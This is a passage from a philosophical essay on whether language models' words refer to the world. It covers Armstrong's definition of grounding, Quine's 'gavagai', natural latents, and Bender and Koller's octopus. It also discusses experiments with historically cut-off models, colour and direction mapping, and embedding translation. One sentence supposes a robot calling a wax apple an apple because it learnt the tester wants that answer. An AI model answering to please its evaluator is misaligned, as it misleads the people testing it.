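In 2020, Armstrong gave a more exact definition for two parties, A and B, which here can be the machine and the tester. Each has a private history of everything it has taken in and done. Each also has a way of turning that history into features, which Armstrong calls its grounding, and a set of probabilities connecting those features, which he calls its syntax. B can't observe A's features directly and has to estimate them from beliefs about A's history, grounding and syntax.

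Let F be one of A's features as B estimates it, and let f be a feature of B's own. Let Q be the probabilities that B assigns, h her history and g her grounding. A's feature is perfectly grounded, in B's view, if she has some feature f for which

Q(F = n | h, g) = Q(f = n | h, g)

for every value n and every history h that she might have.

This must hold for every history, because a machine that guesses at random can satisfy it for some. Suppose the tester has not been to the north shed. She assigns a probability of 0.5 to the apples having gone soft, and 0.5 to the machine classing them as soft. The two probabilities match, but they would also match if the machine's answer depended on a coin toss. If she has instead gone to the shed and found soft apples, her probability that they are soft is close to 1, so her probability that the machine classes them as soft must be close to 1 as well.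 The coin-tossing machine would fail here, because the second probability would still be 0.5.

Armstrong thought perfect grounding was far too much to ask for in general, because B would have to think A's estimate better than her own in every situation. In his example, A and B estimate the number of people in a room, and B should trust A's count if only A is in the room, but her own if only she is. Most grounding is imperfect in this way, and to use it, B needs some idea of what A is in a position to know and what would mislead it. For example, A might count a very lifelike robot as a person in poor light.

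If A reports five people when there are four people and a robot, B needn't conclude that A's word "person" covers robots too, because she can see that anyone might have made the mistake. This is close to Lewis's version of charity, which allows for reasonable mistakes. A tester therefore can't measure grounding just by counting how many of a machine's statements are true. She also has to consider what the machine had the chance to find out.

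An earlier version of this definition included the world, but Armstrong removed it because a speaker can use a feature such as "human being" even if there is no exact definition of one in physics. He thought it was enough for translation if B understands roughly what A means. The tester therefore compares the machine's features with her own, and the world affects this comparison through both their histories.

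### The key to the encyclopaedia

Armstrong illustrated the practical side of grounding with an imaginary encyclopaedia written in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read. The book is useless to us, however much its writers knew. Suppose somebody then finds a short text in both Linear A and English, like the Rosetta Stone, that is enough to translate the language. It contains hardly any information about the world, but it lets us read the whole encyclopaedia.

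He compared this book with one of the same length containing random symbols. Somebody could perhaps devise a key that turned the random book into true statements about the world, but the key would be enormous, because it would have to contain all the information that seemed to come from the book. The real encyclopaedia has a short key because its author had learnt about the same world as its readers.

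We can calculate how unlikely a short key to a random text would be. Suppose the text contains 1,000 symbols, each of which a key translates as "yes" or "no", in answer to 1,000 questions whose answers we could not have guessed from one another. If the text is random, the chance that any particular key makes all the answers correct is 1 in 2^1000. There are 2^100 possible keys that are 100 binary digits long, so the chance that at least one of them works is no more than

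2^100 / 2^1000 = 1 / 2^900.

We could expect some key to work by chance only if keys were about 1,000 digits long, and a key of that length could simply list the answers. So if a 100-digit key makes all the answers correct, chance is not a plausible explanation.

A tester can judge her own interpretations by whether they are much simpler than what they explain. Suppose a robot makes 200 reports about fruit, and many of them are false if "apple" means apple. She could make them all true by deciding that the word means pears on Tuesdays, lemons near a window, and so on, adding a clause for every false report. But an interpretation that needs 200 clauses to make 200 reports true doesn't help her with the next one. If instead 195 of the reports are true when "apple" means apple, she has a much better interpretation, even though it makes the robot wrong five times.

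Simplicity also counts against some of Putnam's permuted interpretations, because an arbitrary shuffling of everything in the universe would need a key listing what each thing is swapped with. But simplicity counts only slightly against Quine's suggestion that each word applies to the rest of the universe instead of the thing itself, because a single sentence can state that rule. "Undetached apple part" is only two words longer than "apple", and a people who had one short word for such parts might find that translation simpler. The criterion is therefore very good at separating meaningful text from noise, but much less good at separating two closely related interpretations of the same text.

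### Rabbits, meals and fur

Armstrong thought that observation could gradually settle many questions about translation, including part of Quine's puzzle about "gavagai". Suppose an interpreter thinks it equally likely that the word means "rabbit" and that it means "cooked meal". She expects to see fur on 98 per cent of rabbits and 5 per cent of cooked meals. (The figures are for illustration, and the second allows for some careless cooks.) A speaker says "gavagai" on three occasions, and each time she looks and sees fur. The probability that the word means "rabbit" is now

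0.98³ / (0.98³ + 0.05³) ≈ 0.9999.

The first sighting alone would have raised the probability from 0.5 to about 0.95. If the fourth gavagai she saw had no fur, the probability would fall only to about 0.994.

Suppose she also considers that "gavagai" might mean "undetached rabbit part". She expects fur 98 per cent of the time on this reading too, so each sighting multiplies its odds against "rabbit" by 0.98/0.98, which is 1. If she began by thinking "rabbit" twice as likely as "undetached rabbit part", she will still think so after any number of sightings.

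Armstrong was content to call the two readings of "gavagai", "rabbit" and "rabbit part", synonyms if nothing in any environment the speaker would typically encounter could separate them. He took the same view of a neural network that has learnt to tell black cats from white dogs. As long as it sees only those animals, we can equally well say that its output means "cat" or "black". Unlike with "gavagai", we can easily separate the two readings, by showing the network a white cat. Even if an interpreter found a strange situation that separated rabbits from rabbit parts, Armstrong thought she still might not know whether the speaker had meant one of them all along or had just extended the word to a new case.

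Armstrong's own version of the example also includes the word "snark", which may mean "fur". The interpreter can then learn from how often the speaker connects the two words, without looking at any animals. If "snark" does mean "fur" and the speaker nearly always describes a gavagai as having snark, "gavagai" is more likely to mean "rabbit". But suppose "snark" could also mean "steam", which the interpreter expects with 90 per cent of cooked meals and, on cold mornings, 2 per cent of rabbits. She considers all four combinations of meanings equally likely, and the speaker reports three gavagais, all with snark.

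| "gavagai" | "snark" | Chance of three reports of snark | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | fur | 0.98³ ≈ 0.941 | 0.56 |
| cooked meal | steam | 0.90³ ≈ 0.729 | 0.44 |
| cooked meal | fur | 0.05³ ≈ 0.0001 | below 0.001 |
| rabbit | steam | 0.02³ ≈ 0.00001 | below 0.001 |

The reports have almost ruled out two of the four combinations of meanings but barely help to distinguish the other two. A connection between words is evidence about what they mean together, and the interpreter might need only one look at some snark to decide between the two remaining combinations.

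The same behaviour can also be explained by a difference in meaning or a difference in belief. If the speaker has only ever seen white rabbits, "gavagai" might mean "white rabbit", or it might mean "rabbit" and the speaker might believe that all rabbits are white. Armstrong points out that both would lead to the same behaviour in every situation the speaker has encountered so far. The same may be true of a robot that has only ever seen red apples, and even its reaction to its first green one might not show whether its word had meant "red apple" or "apple".

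### An interpretation that works for the wrong reasons

Armstrong's definition measures grounding by how well B's estimate of A's feature matches a feature of her own, whether or not she understands how A works. He imagined a creature that feels fear and disgust together whenever it is cold and at no other time. B thinks the creature has a single internal feature, "cold", and uses it to predict the temperature. Her predictions are excellent, so she considers the feature well grounded, even though the creature has no such feature. Armstrong accepted that, in the limit, B could be wrong about everything inside A and still find A's symbols perfectly grounded.

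For many purposes, this is a strength. People judged the meaning of each other's words for thousands of years while holding very mistaken ideas about the brain. But Armstrong's 2018 definition also admits things that most people wouldn't call symbols. The width of a tree's rings can help us predict how wet past summers were, so by this definition a ring is a symbol for rain. Coelho Mollo and Millière would deny that the ring represents rain unless it had acquired the function of carrying that information.

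Armstrong's approach resembles that of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. Byrne's *Interpretivism* explains Dennett's view with the example of a chess computer. The computer is so complicated that its physical make-up and design are of little practical use in predicting its moves. It works better to treat the computer as an intelligent opponent that wants to win and, say, thinks it should get its queen out early. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. He claimed that a system really believes something if the belief appears in the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to believing than this.

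Dennett's interpreter uses a system's beliefs to predict what the system will do, whereas Armstrong's interpreter uses the system's symbols to predict the world. One kind of prediction can succeed when the other fails. If a man thinks his house is full of ghosts, we can predict that he will sleep in the garden, but we can't learn about any ghosts from his reports. We can infer past rainfall from a tree's rings, but we gain nothing by supposing that the tree wants or believes anything. A tester would therefore do well to check both kinds of prediction. Suppose a robot says that there are apples in the shed, and when somebody asks for apples, it goes to the shed and comes back with some. Treating "apple" as the robot's word for apples has then helped the tester predict both what the robot would do and where the apples were.

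Byrne thinks Dennett and Davidson both hold a view he calls interpretivism. It says that somebody has a belief if and only if an ideal and suitably informed human interpreter would be disposed to attribute it to them, and that we can know this without investigating particular cases. He thinks it is false. In one of his examples, you are walking alone in a forest and glimpse a rabbit in tall grass. You think "Lo, a rabbit", give no sign of having seen it, and forget it by the end of the walk. An interpreter who watched your every movement would miss the belief. But you did have it, because if you had met a rabbit hunter a moment later, you would have mentioned the rabbit. The interpreter would need to know what you would have done in situations that never arose, and she can't always learn that by watching what you actually did.

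Byrne adds that an interpreter might be unable to learn the subject's language, and might also attribute beliefs that the subject lacks. Someone who looks at a cup, says there is a cup on the table and reaches for it may secretly suspect an illusion and be playing along. Similarly, a robot might recognise that the wax apple is wax but call it an apple because it has learnt that the tester wants that answer.

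These objections are less serious for Armstrong than for Dennett, because Armstrong doesn't say that B will discover everything A believes. But the encyclopaedia raises a similar difficulty for him. He says that when people lost the meaning of Linear A, the grounding was lost too, and that the bilingual text would restore it. So a Minoan scribe's word for olives was grounded until the last reader died, and would be grounded again if an archaeologist found the bilingual text. Most people would probably say the word on the tablet was about olives the whole time. Armstrong calls a text of this kind "potentially grounded", and explains its short key by saying that its author was a grounded agent. This suggests that the scribe's symbols were already connected with the world before anybody else interpreted them.

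Harnad wanted to explain that connection, and no amount of success by an outside interpreter shows how a symbol's meaning could belong to the system itself. Interpretation also can't account for all meaning because, as Byrne points out, interpretivism assumes an interpreter who already has beliefs. If all meaning came from interpretation, we would need a second interpreter to give meaning to the first one's thoughts, a third for the second's, and so on.

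Still, the two approaches may lead to similar tests. A robot that passed T3, Harnad's version of the Turing test for robots, would also score very well on Armstrong's measure in a wide range of environments. Harnad and Armstrong would disagree much more about the encyclopaedia, which has no senses and can't act. Under Armstrong's definition, its words can be fully grounded for anyone with the key, while Harnad would say they mean something only to the reader.

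### Concepts that are bound to translate

A tester who relied only on Armstrong's definition would have to test her interpretation by seeing how well it predicted. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask whether two parties can ever be guaranteed that their concepts will translate. They consider two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make exactly the same predictions about some observations but may explain them differently. Each uses latent variables, which are quantities in a model that explain the observations. If a die lands on six too often, for example, its bias is a latent variable.

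A natural latent has to meet two conditions with respect to a pair of observations:

1. **Mediation.** Once we know the latent variable, neither observation tells us anything more about the other.
2. **Redundancy.** We can work out the latent variable from either observation alone.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container is approximately a natural latent. A thermometer would give the same reading in either of two well-separated regions, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the exact motions of the molecules in one region from those in the other.

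Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent variable, like Alice's, meets the first condition, so it accounts for everything the two observations have in common. They prove that Alice can be sure of working out her variable from Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. Intuitively, if hers is a natural latent, it can be read off either observation, so it is part of what the observations have in common. Bob's variable accounts for everything they have in common, so it must contain the information in hers. Conversely, Bob could use either observation as his latent variable. To be sure of working out her variable, Alice must therefore be able to recover it from each observation separately, which is the redundancy condition.

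Suppose two photographs show the same apple. Each reveals whether the apple is a Bramley or a Cox, and each has different random specks of dust. Alice's latent variable is the variety, and Bob's is the variety together with the pattern of dust in the first photograph. Bob's is needlessly complicated, but Alice can still recover hers from it by ignoring the dust. If Alice's variable also included the dust in the first photograph, and Bob's included the dust in the second instead, she could not recover hers from his.

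The theorem also covers cases where the conditions hold only approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether it mostly came up heads or tails, then does the same again. Unless the coin is nearly fair, she will almost certainly get the same result both times. On average, somebody who knows the second batch of flips lacks only about 0.058 bits of information about the first result. Wentworth and Lorell show that somebody who knows the coin's bias lacks at most about 0.12 bits about that result.

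If Alice and Bob both use natural latents for the same observations, each can work out the other's latents from their own. Fahrenheit and Celsius temperatures are related in this way, so the result makes precise Davidson's comparison between schemes of reference and temperature scales. It does not distinguish "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part", however. The two are always present together, so Alice and Bob could translate perfectly even if one of them thought in terms of parts.

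The guarantee depends on Alice and Bob agreeing about what to expect and how to divide what they observe into separate pieces. A tester and a text-only model might agree about which words are likely to follow "Bramley", but the model has no expectations about photographs to compare with the tester's. Wentworth and Lorell also say that two parties who wanted to communicate would still have to find out which words stand for which latent variables. Their theorem shows that a translation exists under certain conditions, but the tester has to find it by the kind of trial and error that Armstrong describes.

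### Physics up to 1904

In 2020, Armstrong used his account of grounding to predict that OpenAI's GPT series of language models would level off at or near the best human ability, because their symbols were almost certainly ungrounded. He reasoned that a system could learn to write like a person either by building an accurate picture of the physics and biology behind what people write, or by finding a simpler model of human text. The success of the early GPT models suggested that the simpler model was enough. As long as it was, training would not push a system towards the more accurate picture, and Armstrong thought it very unlikely that a system would get there by small improvements.

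He also proposed a test in which developers would give GPT-3, or one of its successors, all the physics papers written up to 1904 and see whether it came up with special and general relativity. He said he would be "extremely surprised, and mildly terrified" if it did, because he thought it could do so only if it understood what physics was in a grounded way.

The forecast does not obviously follow from his own definition. He counted the Linear A encyclopaedia as grounded for anyone with a short key, though it has no more contact with the world than GPT-3 had. English speakers already have the key to a language model's output. If a model's statements about apples are mostly true, they help a reader predict what apples are like, so by his measure the model's "apple" is grounded at least in that context. His argument for a ceiling concerns what the training rewards. He listed reinforcement learning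 (training by reward for success) and human ranking of outputs among the things that could push a system towards a better model of the world, and developers now use both heavily.

The forecast looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2020. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* reports that AlphaProof, Gemini and GPT-5 have achieved gold-level scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Humans can reach these scores too, but even a system that proved theorems no human could prove would tell us little about what its word "apple" refers to. A proof is correct if each step follows from earlier ones, and a program can check this from the form of the symbols alone. The Olympiad results are evidence of capability, but they are evidence of grounding only to the extent that a system's answers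 help us predict facts about numbers.

Relativity would be a better test because it makes claims about things that instruments can measure. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses general relativity as a case study to argue that language models lack the means to discover it. Einstein described discovery as an intuitive jump from experience to axioms, followed by deductions from the axioms. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks that language models are rapidly mastering the deductions but can't make the jump. According to The Decoder, he concedes that a model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, and that models can already choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis. He doubts that they can invent an explanation that nobody has yet put into words. Someone would have to run Armstrong's experiment to find out whether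 he is right, because his paper offers only an argument.

The experiment needs a model that has never read about relativity. Telling a current model to forget what happened after 1904 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes. Several groups have instead trained models from scratch on old texts. *GPT-1905*, which comes closest to Armstrong's cutoff, has 3.29 billion weights and was trained on about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English books and newspapers published before 1905. Its training text covers Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electrons, but not special relativity.

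A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion weights and learnt from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) ask whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, but they don't report trying it. They tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write programs in Python, a modern programming language, after seeing a few examples. These models did far worse than matching models trained on the web, and their only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, the model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests the model understood inverse functions. If so, that is again evidence about capability, because the model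 could have learnt how addition and subtraction are related without its words referring to anything outside the text.

Keeping later knowledge out is also hard. An earlier version of talkie had learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and the 13-billion-weight version has learned some details of the Second World War. Misdated modern documents and old books with new introductions can get into the training text. Levine and colleagues also used current Claude models to train talkie in conversation, and admit that this has influenced its behaviour. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes testing a model on 2,344 historical events. If the model can recall events from after its cutoff, later text has leaked in, but a failure to recall them is reassuring only if it does well on earlier events. A model that produced relativity would have to pass a very strict test of this kind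 before anyone could rule out that its training text had included Einstein's work.

Suppose the model did pass, and worked out from papers written before 1905 how far the sun bends starlight, which astronomers first measured in 1919. By Armstrong's definition, this would be excellent evidence of grounding. The key would be ordinary English and the prediction would be about the world, but the answer would not be in the key or in anything the model had read. Harnad could still say that the model's words meant nothing to the model itself.

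A failure would be much weaker evidence than a success. GPT-1905 is far smaller than GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, so it might fail for lack of capacity. And nobody doubts that physicists in 1904 were referring to light when they used the word "light", yet nearly all of them had read some of the same papers and failed to discover relativity.

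## How much text alone reveals about the world it describes

GPT-1905 learnt about light entirely from books and newspapers. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural-language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that no amount of text would be enough to teach a model what a word like "light" refers to, even with a bigger network. Their best-known argument is a story about an octopus.

### An octopus on the line

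Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and type messages to each other through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict accurately how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

A may not notice the deception as long as she only chats about her day. Then she invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, so it can't follow the instructions. It answers "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said so in similar conversations. A may be happy with this reply, but only because she supplies its meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases her, and she begs for advice on making a weapon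 out of two sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail the Turing test at this point.

By form, they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. By meaning, they mean a relation between forms and something outside language, in particular what speakers are trying to communicate. Their argument has these steps:

1. Meaning relates expressions to something that is not language.
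2. A system that learns only from form observes only the expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation by observing only one of the two sides it connects.
4. So a system that learns only from form can't learn meaning.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Bender and Koller support with two more examples. In the first, developers train a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, then ask it what a program will output, although its training included no examples of programs running. In the second, they train a model on a great deal of English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to show which words go with which pictures, then show it a photograph and ask how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests seem ridiculously unfair, which they say is the point, because the training left out what the model needs.

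They also argue that children don't learn language from form alone. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and toddlers learn words much better from someone attending to the same object they are. This is good evidence about children, but weaker evidence about a machine that reads far more words than any child hears.

### What more eavesdropping would teach

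Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, suggests that the octopus might only need to hear different conversations. Suppose it also taps a cable between C and D, who have become expert at fighting off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. After listening for long enough, it could give A excellent advice on fighting off a bear. Gubelmann also repeats Sahlgren and Carlsson's point that very few people could help someone facing a bear, yet nobody concludes that the rest don't understand English.

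This seems right about advice. In 2019, Bender and Koller typed A's plea into GPT-2, an early language model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Gubelmann points out that later models have done well at many linguistic tasks that people had thought were beyond them. But giving good advice about sticks is different from picking out a stick. Bender and Koller also said that the octopus couldn't choose the right object from several in front of it, and C and D's conversation doesn't obviously help with that. For a tester interested in reference, the ability to pick out objects matters more than the ability to give advice.

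Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that meaning depends on reference. We understand "aphid-sized accordion", although there presumably aren't any. We could also recognise postage stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, or, if ants had a postal service, stamps made of scent, though nobody learnt the word by considering all these possible referents. Roughly, a stamp is something people pay for and attach to a letter so that somebody will deliver it. Piantadosi and Hill favour conceptual role theory, on which a concept gets its meaning mainly from relations of this kind with other concepts. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, which matters for some concepts and not others.

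They think text can teach a model many of these relations because people's concepts shaped the text. Similarly, someone can work out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movements, because gravity produced those movements. In some cases, one can even reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one of them. In their view, experiments must settle whether training on text actually recovers people's concepts.

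This is a good answer to the claim that the octopus's words mean nothing. But Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks some aspects of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like. They also say that someone who has the right relations between concepts can determine what a word refers to, which is more doubtful. Their account of stamps would help a stranger find a stamp in a drawer only if the stranger already knew which things were letters. As with the permutation argument, much depends on whether anything holds some of the relations fixed.

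*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) objects instead to describing text as mere form, because its writers had already given the words their meanings. This objection, like Putnam's point about elms, may explain how a model could inherit reference, but it doesn't explain how the octopus could find a coconut.

Gubelmann goes further and argues that the grounding problem doesn't apply to language models at all. On his account, Harnad's problem came from a theory that the mind works by manipulating inner symbols, often called a language of thought. Nobody uses those symbols in public, so it is unclear what gives them meaning. But English words get their meaning from a community's norms about when it is correct to use them. These norms leave patterns in what people write, and a model can learn the norms from those patterns. Gubelmann sees no good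 reason to think that a model also contains symbols like those of a language of thought, though he says he would have to reconsider if researchers found them.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) replies that taking part in a practice with norms requires experience, intentions and accountability. On this view, people use language models within such a practice, but the models don't take part in it. Another difficulty is that some norms are about the world. For example, someone who says "This is an apple" should be indicating an apple. A model could learn from text that people expect this, and even explain the norm well, but it could not follow the norm without some way of telling whether an apple was there. So for sentences like this one, Gubelmann's account still needs something like Putnam's entry rules.

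### What a perfect learner could work out

Bender and Koller acknowledge a gap in their Java example. Programmers write tests into their code, such as a line stating that two expressions should have the same value. A model that read enough of these lines might work out what programs do without running one. Bender and Koller answer that somebody would first have to equip the model to recognise and interpret the tests, which would give it partial grounding. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) ask how much such statements could teach a learner with unlimited data.

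Merrill and colleagues consider a learner that can submit any two expressions and a context, meaning the text before and after them. The learner is told only whether the expressions have the same value in that context. It can make any number of queries, but it must eventually stop and produce a representation of each expression. It succeeds if a second program, which can't make queries, can always determine from two representations and a context whether the expressions have the same value there. They call this emulation.

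They prove that it is possible for any language in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Sums are an example, since 2+6 is 8 in every context. The learner can use this method:

1. List every possible string of symbols in a fixed order, with shorter strings first.
2. Compare the expression with each string in turn.
3. Stop at the first string with the same value, and use that string's position in the list as the representation.

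The search always ends because it eventually reaches the expression itself. For both "2+6" and "4+4", it stops at "8", so the two get the same representation. The learner can now identify equal sums without mistakes. But it has only sorted the expressions into groups, and it cannot learn from this method that one group stands for the number of arms on an octopus.

Emulation can be impossible if an expression's value changes with its context, as the referent of "it" does in English. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of programs that each contain a number n and print whether n is less than a hidden number M. M can be any whole number, or it can be infinite, which makes the answer always "True". If a learner asks about every n up to 1,000,000 and the answer is "True" each time, M could be infinite or it could be 1,000,001. The learner has received the same answers in both cases, so it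 has to produce the same representations. But the correct answer for n = 1,000,001 is "True" if M is infinite and "False" if M is 1,000,001. However many questions the learner asks, the same problem arises at a larger number.

This result is precise, but it shows less about the limits of text than it seems to. Someone who had run a finite number of these programs and then had to answer from memory would face the same difficulty, because they too would have finite evidence about infinitely many cases. Merrill and colleagues also require the learner never to make a mistake. They note that if n couldn't exceed a million, the learner could find M by repeatedly halving the range, which would take about 20 questions.

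They don't claim to have proved anything about English, but they suspect it would be harder to learn than code, partly because the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on things outside the text. If A writes "That one is ripe" while looking at a coconut, no comparison of sentences is guaranteed to show which one she means.

### Maps, colours and rotated worlds

Ordinary writing reveals a surprising amount about how things are arranged. *Language, Environment, and Robotic Navigation* (2024) describes research in which representations of city names reproduced a map of the United States. The representations came from Latent Semantic Analysis, an early method that represents each word by the words that occur near it. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) also reports that some properties of maps can be retrieved from how often words occur together. This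 is presumably because people tend to mention neighbouring cities in the same sentence.

Colour words work in a similar way. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared models' representations of colour words with CIELAB, a system that arranges colours so that the distance between two of them reflects how different they look to people. They found a significant match using two methods of comparison. The models had learnt from text, for example, that orange belongs between red and yellow. The match was better on average for warm colours than for cool ones.

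But an arrangement doesn't show where anything is. If we know only the distances between cities, we can draw the map upside down or as a mirror image, and every distance will still be right. Somebody has to tell us which way is north. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested how much a model could do once it had a few examples that gave it this kind of information.

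The researchers tested four versions of GPT-2, with between 124 million and 1.5 billion weights, and the much larger GPT-3. Each model could take in only text, so they represented places as small grids of zeros with a single 1. If the 1 was in the top right corner, the answer was "northeast". They represented each of 367 colours by the three numbers that tell a screen how much red, green and blue to show. Each prompt contained worked examples followed by a new case, and the researchers did not change the models' weights. In the harder version of the test, the new case was a concept that the examples had left out. For instance, the examples might show north and east but not south and west, or the primary and secondary colours and various shades of red but not navy blue.

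A model could have memorised tables of colours from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also moved the answers around. In the rotated worlds, they turned all the directions or colours together, or swapped pairs such as "left" and "right". Someone lost in the woods who points east and believes it is north will conclude that south is to the west, and a model that knew how the directions were related should adapt in the same way. In the random worlds, they assigned the names without any pattern, so knowing the relations would be no help. These are GPT-3's results on the concepts it hadn't been shown:

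| | Original world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing among the relevant words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | 0% |

Given three attempts, the model got 60 per cent of the compass directions right in the original world, 61 per cent in the rotated ones and 9 per cent in the random one. The GPT-2 models got at most 14 per cent right on the first attempt in the original worlds.

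GPT-3 was wrong more often than right, even with generous scoring that counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". The comparison between worlds is more impressive than the scores. Rotation made almost no difference to performance, but destroying the pattern made a large difference. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that, for the colours, this would be very hard to explain if the model were using a look-up table. The model seems to have learnt how the words were related and used the examples to find out where they belonged.

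Later models do not all do well at spatial tasks posed in text. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) compares pass rates in eight languages. On one task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 81.1 per cent of the time in Chinese and never in Japanese. On the same task, SmolLM2, which has only 1.7 billion weights, passed every time in Arabic and Thai but never in English. SmolLM2 probably kept giving one answer that happened to be correct in some versions, since its understanding of space is unlikely to vary so much between languages. A high score on such a task is therefore not evidence of what a model has learnt without a control like Patel and Pavlick's random world.

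Even when GPT-3 succeeded, it connected words only with more text. The three numbers for red represent the color because a screen turns them into red light, and GPT-3 had no access to that light.

### Translating without a dictionary

Two arrangements of words can sometimes be matched without any examples of which words correspond. Suppose that, in a model of English, "apple" is 2 units from "pear" and 7 from "hammer", and "pear" is 8 from "hammer". In an unknown language, the words x and y are 8 units apart, y and z are 2 apart, and x and z are 7 apart. Only one pairing preserves all three distances, in which x is "hammer", y is "pear" and z is "apple". If "apple" and "pear" had been equally far from "hammer", two pairings would have worked, and we couldn't have told which word meant "apple" and which meant "pear".

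Researchers have matched real vocabularies this way. The distances match only roughly, but there are thousands of words to compare. Piantadosi and Hill cite work from 2017 in which Lample and colleagues translated between languages without being told which words or phrases had the same meaning. Bender and Koller wrote that if such systems became as accurate as those that learn from existing translations, this would seem to contradict their argument. But they suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding.

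Newer work applies the idea to embeddings, the lists of numbers that networks use to represent passages of text. Two networks may give the same passage completely different embeddings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a system called vec2vec to convert both networks' embeddings into a shared form, without any information about which embeddings came from the same passage.

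In one test, vec2vec translated a passage's embedding into the form used by a network called GTR, and the researchers looked for the closest match among GTR's own embeddings of 8,192 passages. The closest match was the right one 99 per cent of the time. With a naive method, the right one ranked about 4,169th on average, roughly the same as chance, and with a better alternative it ranked about 2,774th. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) has since matched embeddings with much simpler, linear transformations.

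These methods match one set of symbols with another. If a method pairs z with "apple", an English speaker learns what z refers to, so such a method could in principle replace the bilingual text in Armstrong's story about Linear A. A reader who knew neither language would learn only that the two words correspond, because the pairing connects them to apples only if one of them already refers to apples.

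The method also relies on the two bodies of text describing similar worlds. In the test with GTR, all the passages came from one collection, Natural Questions, so both networks represented the same kind of material. In a country without apples, people might bake pears in pies, press them for cider and give them to teachers. A method that compared only the arrangements of words would probably pair that country's word for pears with "apple". It would also be likely to pair Boston's "robin" with Leeds's "robin", unless people in both cities wrote a great deal about the birds' eggs. Before anyone knew chemistry, it would have paired our "water" with the word for XYZ on Twin Earth, with no sign of a mismatch.

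Matching text with pictures is more promising, because a picture of a dog usually has a real dog among its causes. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues) compared four families of language models with three kinds of vision model, which learn from images. It found that the language models' representations partly converge towards the arrangement of the vision models' representations. How well the two match depends on how common a word is, how many senses it has and how widely its representations scatter.

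Partial convergence counts against Bender and Koller's example of the unlabelled photographs. If English words and pictures are arranged similarly enough, a model with plenty of both could work out which words go with which pictures, even without being given any links between them. Bender and Koller thought it would have no way to learn this. Partial convergence doesn't show that the model could count the jumping dogs in a picture, but it does show that the task isn't impossible in the way they supposed. Their octopus example is different because the octopus never sees any pictures.

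*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) surveys evidence of this sort, including some from sound and brain activity, and concludes that text alone can encode "implicit grounding". That description is reasonable if it means that the arrangement learnt from text would fit the world once something connected the two, but misleading if it means that the arrangement makes the connection by itself.

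### Left and right by radio

For some words, we can say exactly what no amount of text would reveal. Suppose we are exchanging radio messages with people on a distant planet who have learnt English from us, and we want to explain which of our hands is the left one. The science writer Martin Gardner called this the Ozma problem, after a 1960 project that listened for radio signals from other stars.

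We could explain "up" as the direction away from the centre of a planet, and "forwards" as the way people normally walk. But explaining "left" seems to need another word of the same kind. Left is the side to the west of someone facing north, the direction the top of a wheel moves when it turns anticlockwise, and the side of the chest where most people feel their heart beating. If our correspondents have "left" and "right" the wrong way round, they will misunderstand "west" and "anticlockwise" to match and imagine our hearts on the wrong side, so everything we tell them will still seem consistent.

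Sending a picture wouldn't help us explain "left" and "right". We might send the rows 100, 100 and 110 and say that each 1 is a dark square and that the first row goes at the top. They will see a letter L if they set out each row from left to right, but its mirror image if they set it out from right to left. We can't tell them which to do without using the words we are trying to explain.

The mirror-image problem is harder to fix than Putnam's permutations. To swap an apple with a plate, we also had to reinterpret "rests on", and a correspondent who knew what resting was could object. A mirror image preserves what rests on what, every distance, and which things are above or between others, so the correspondents could understand all these relations perfectly and still not know left from right.

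An object that both sides can observe would solve the problem, as long as it differs from its mirror image. We could send a glove and say that it fits the left hand. We could also use the radio signal itself, because a radio wave can twist like a corkscrew as it travels, and they could measure which way it twisted. But they would then be learning from the physical wave as well as the message it carried, so we would no longer be communicating by text alone.

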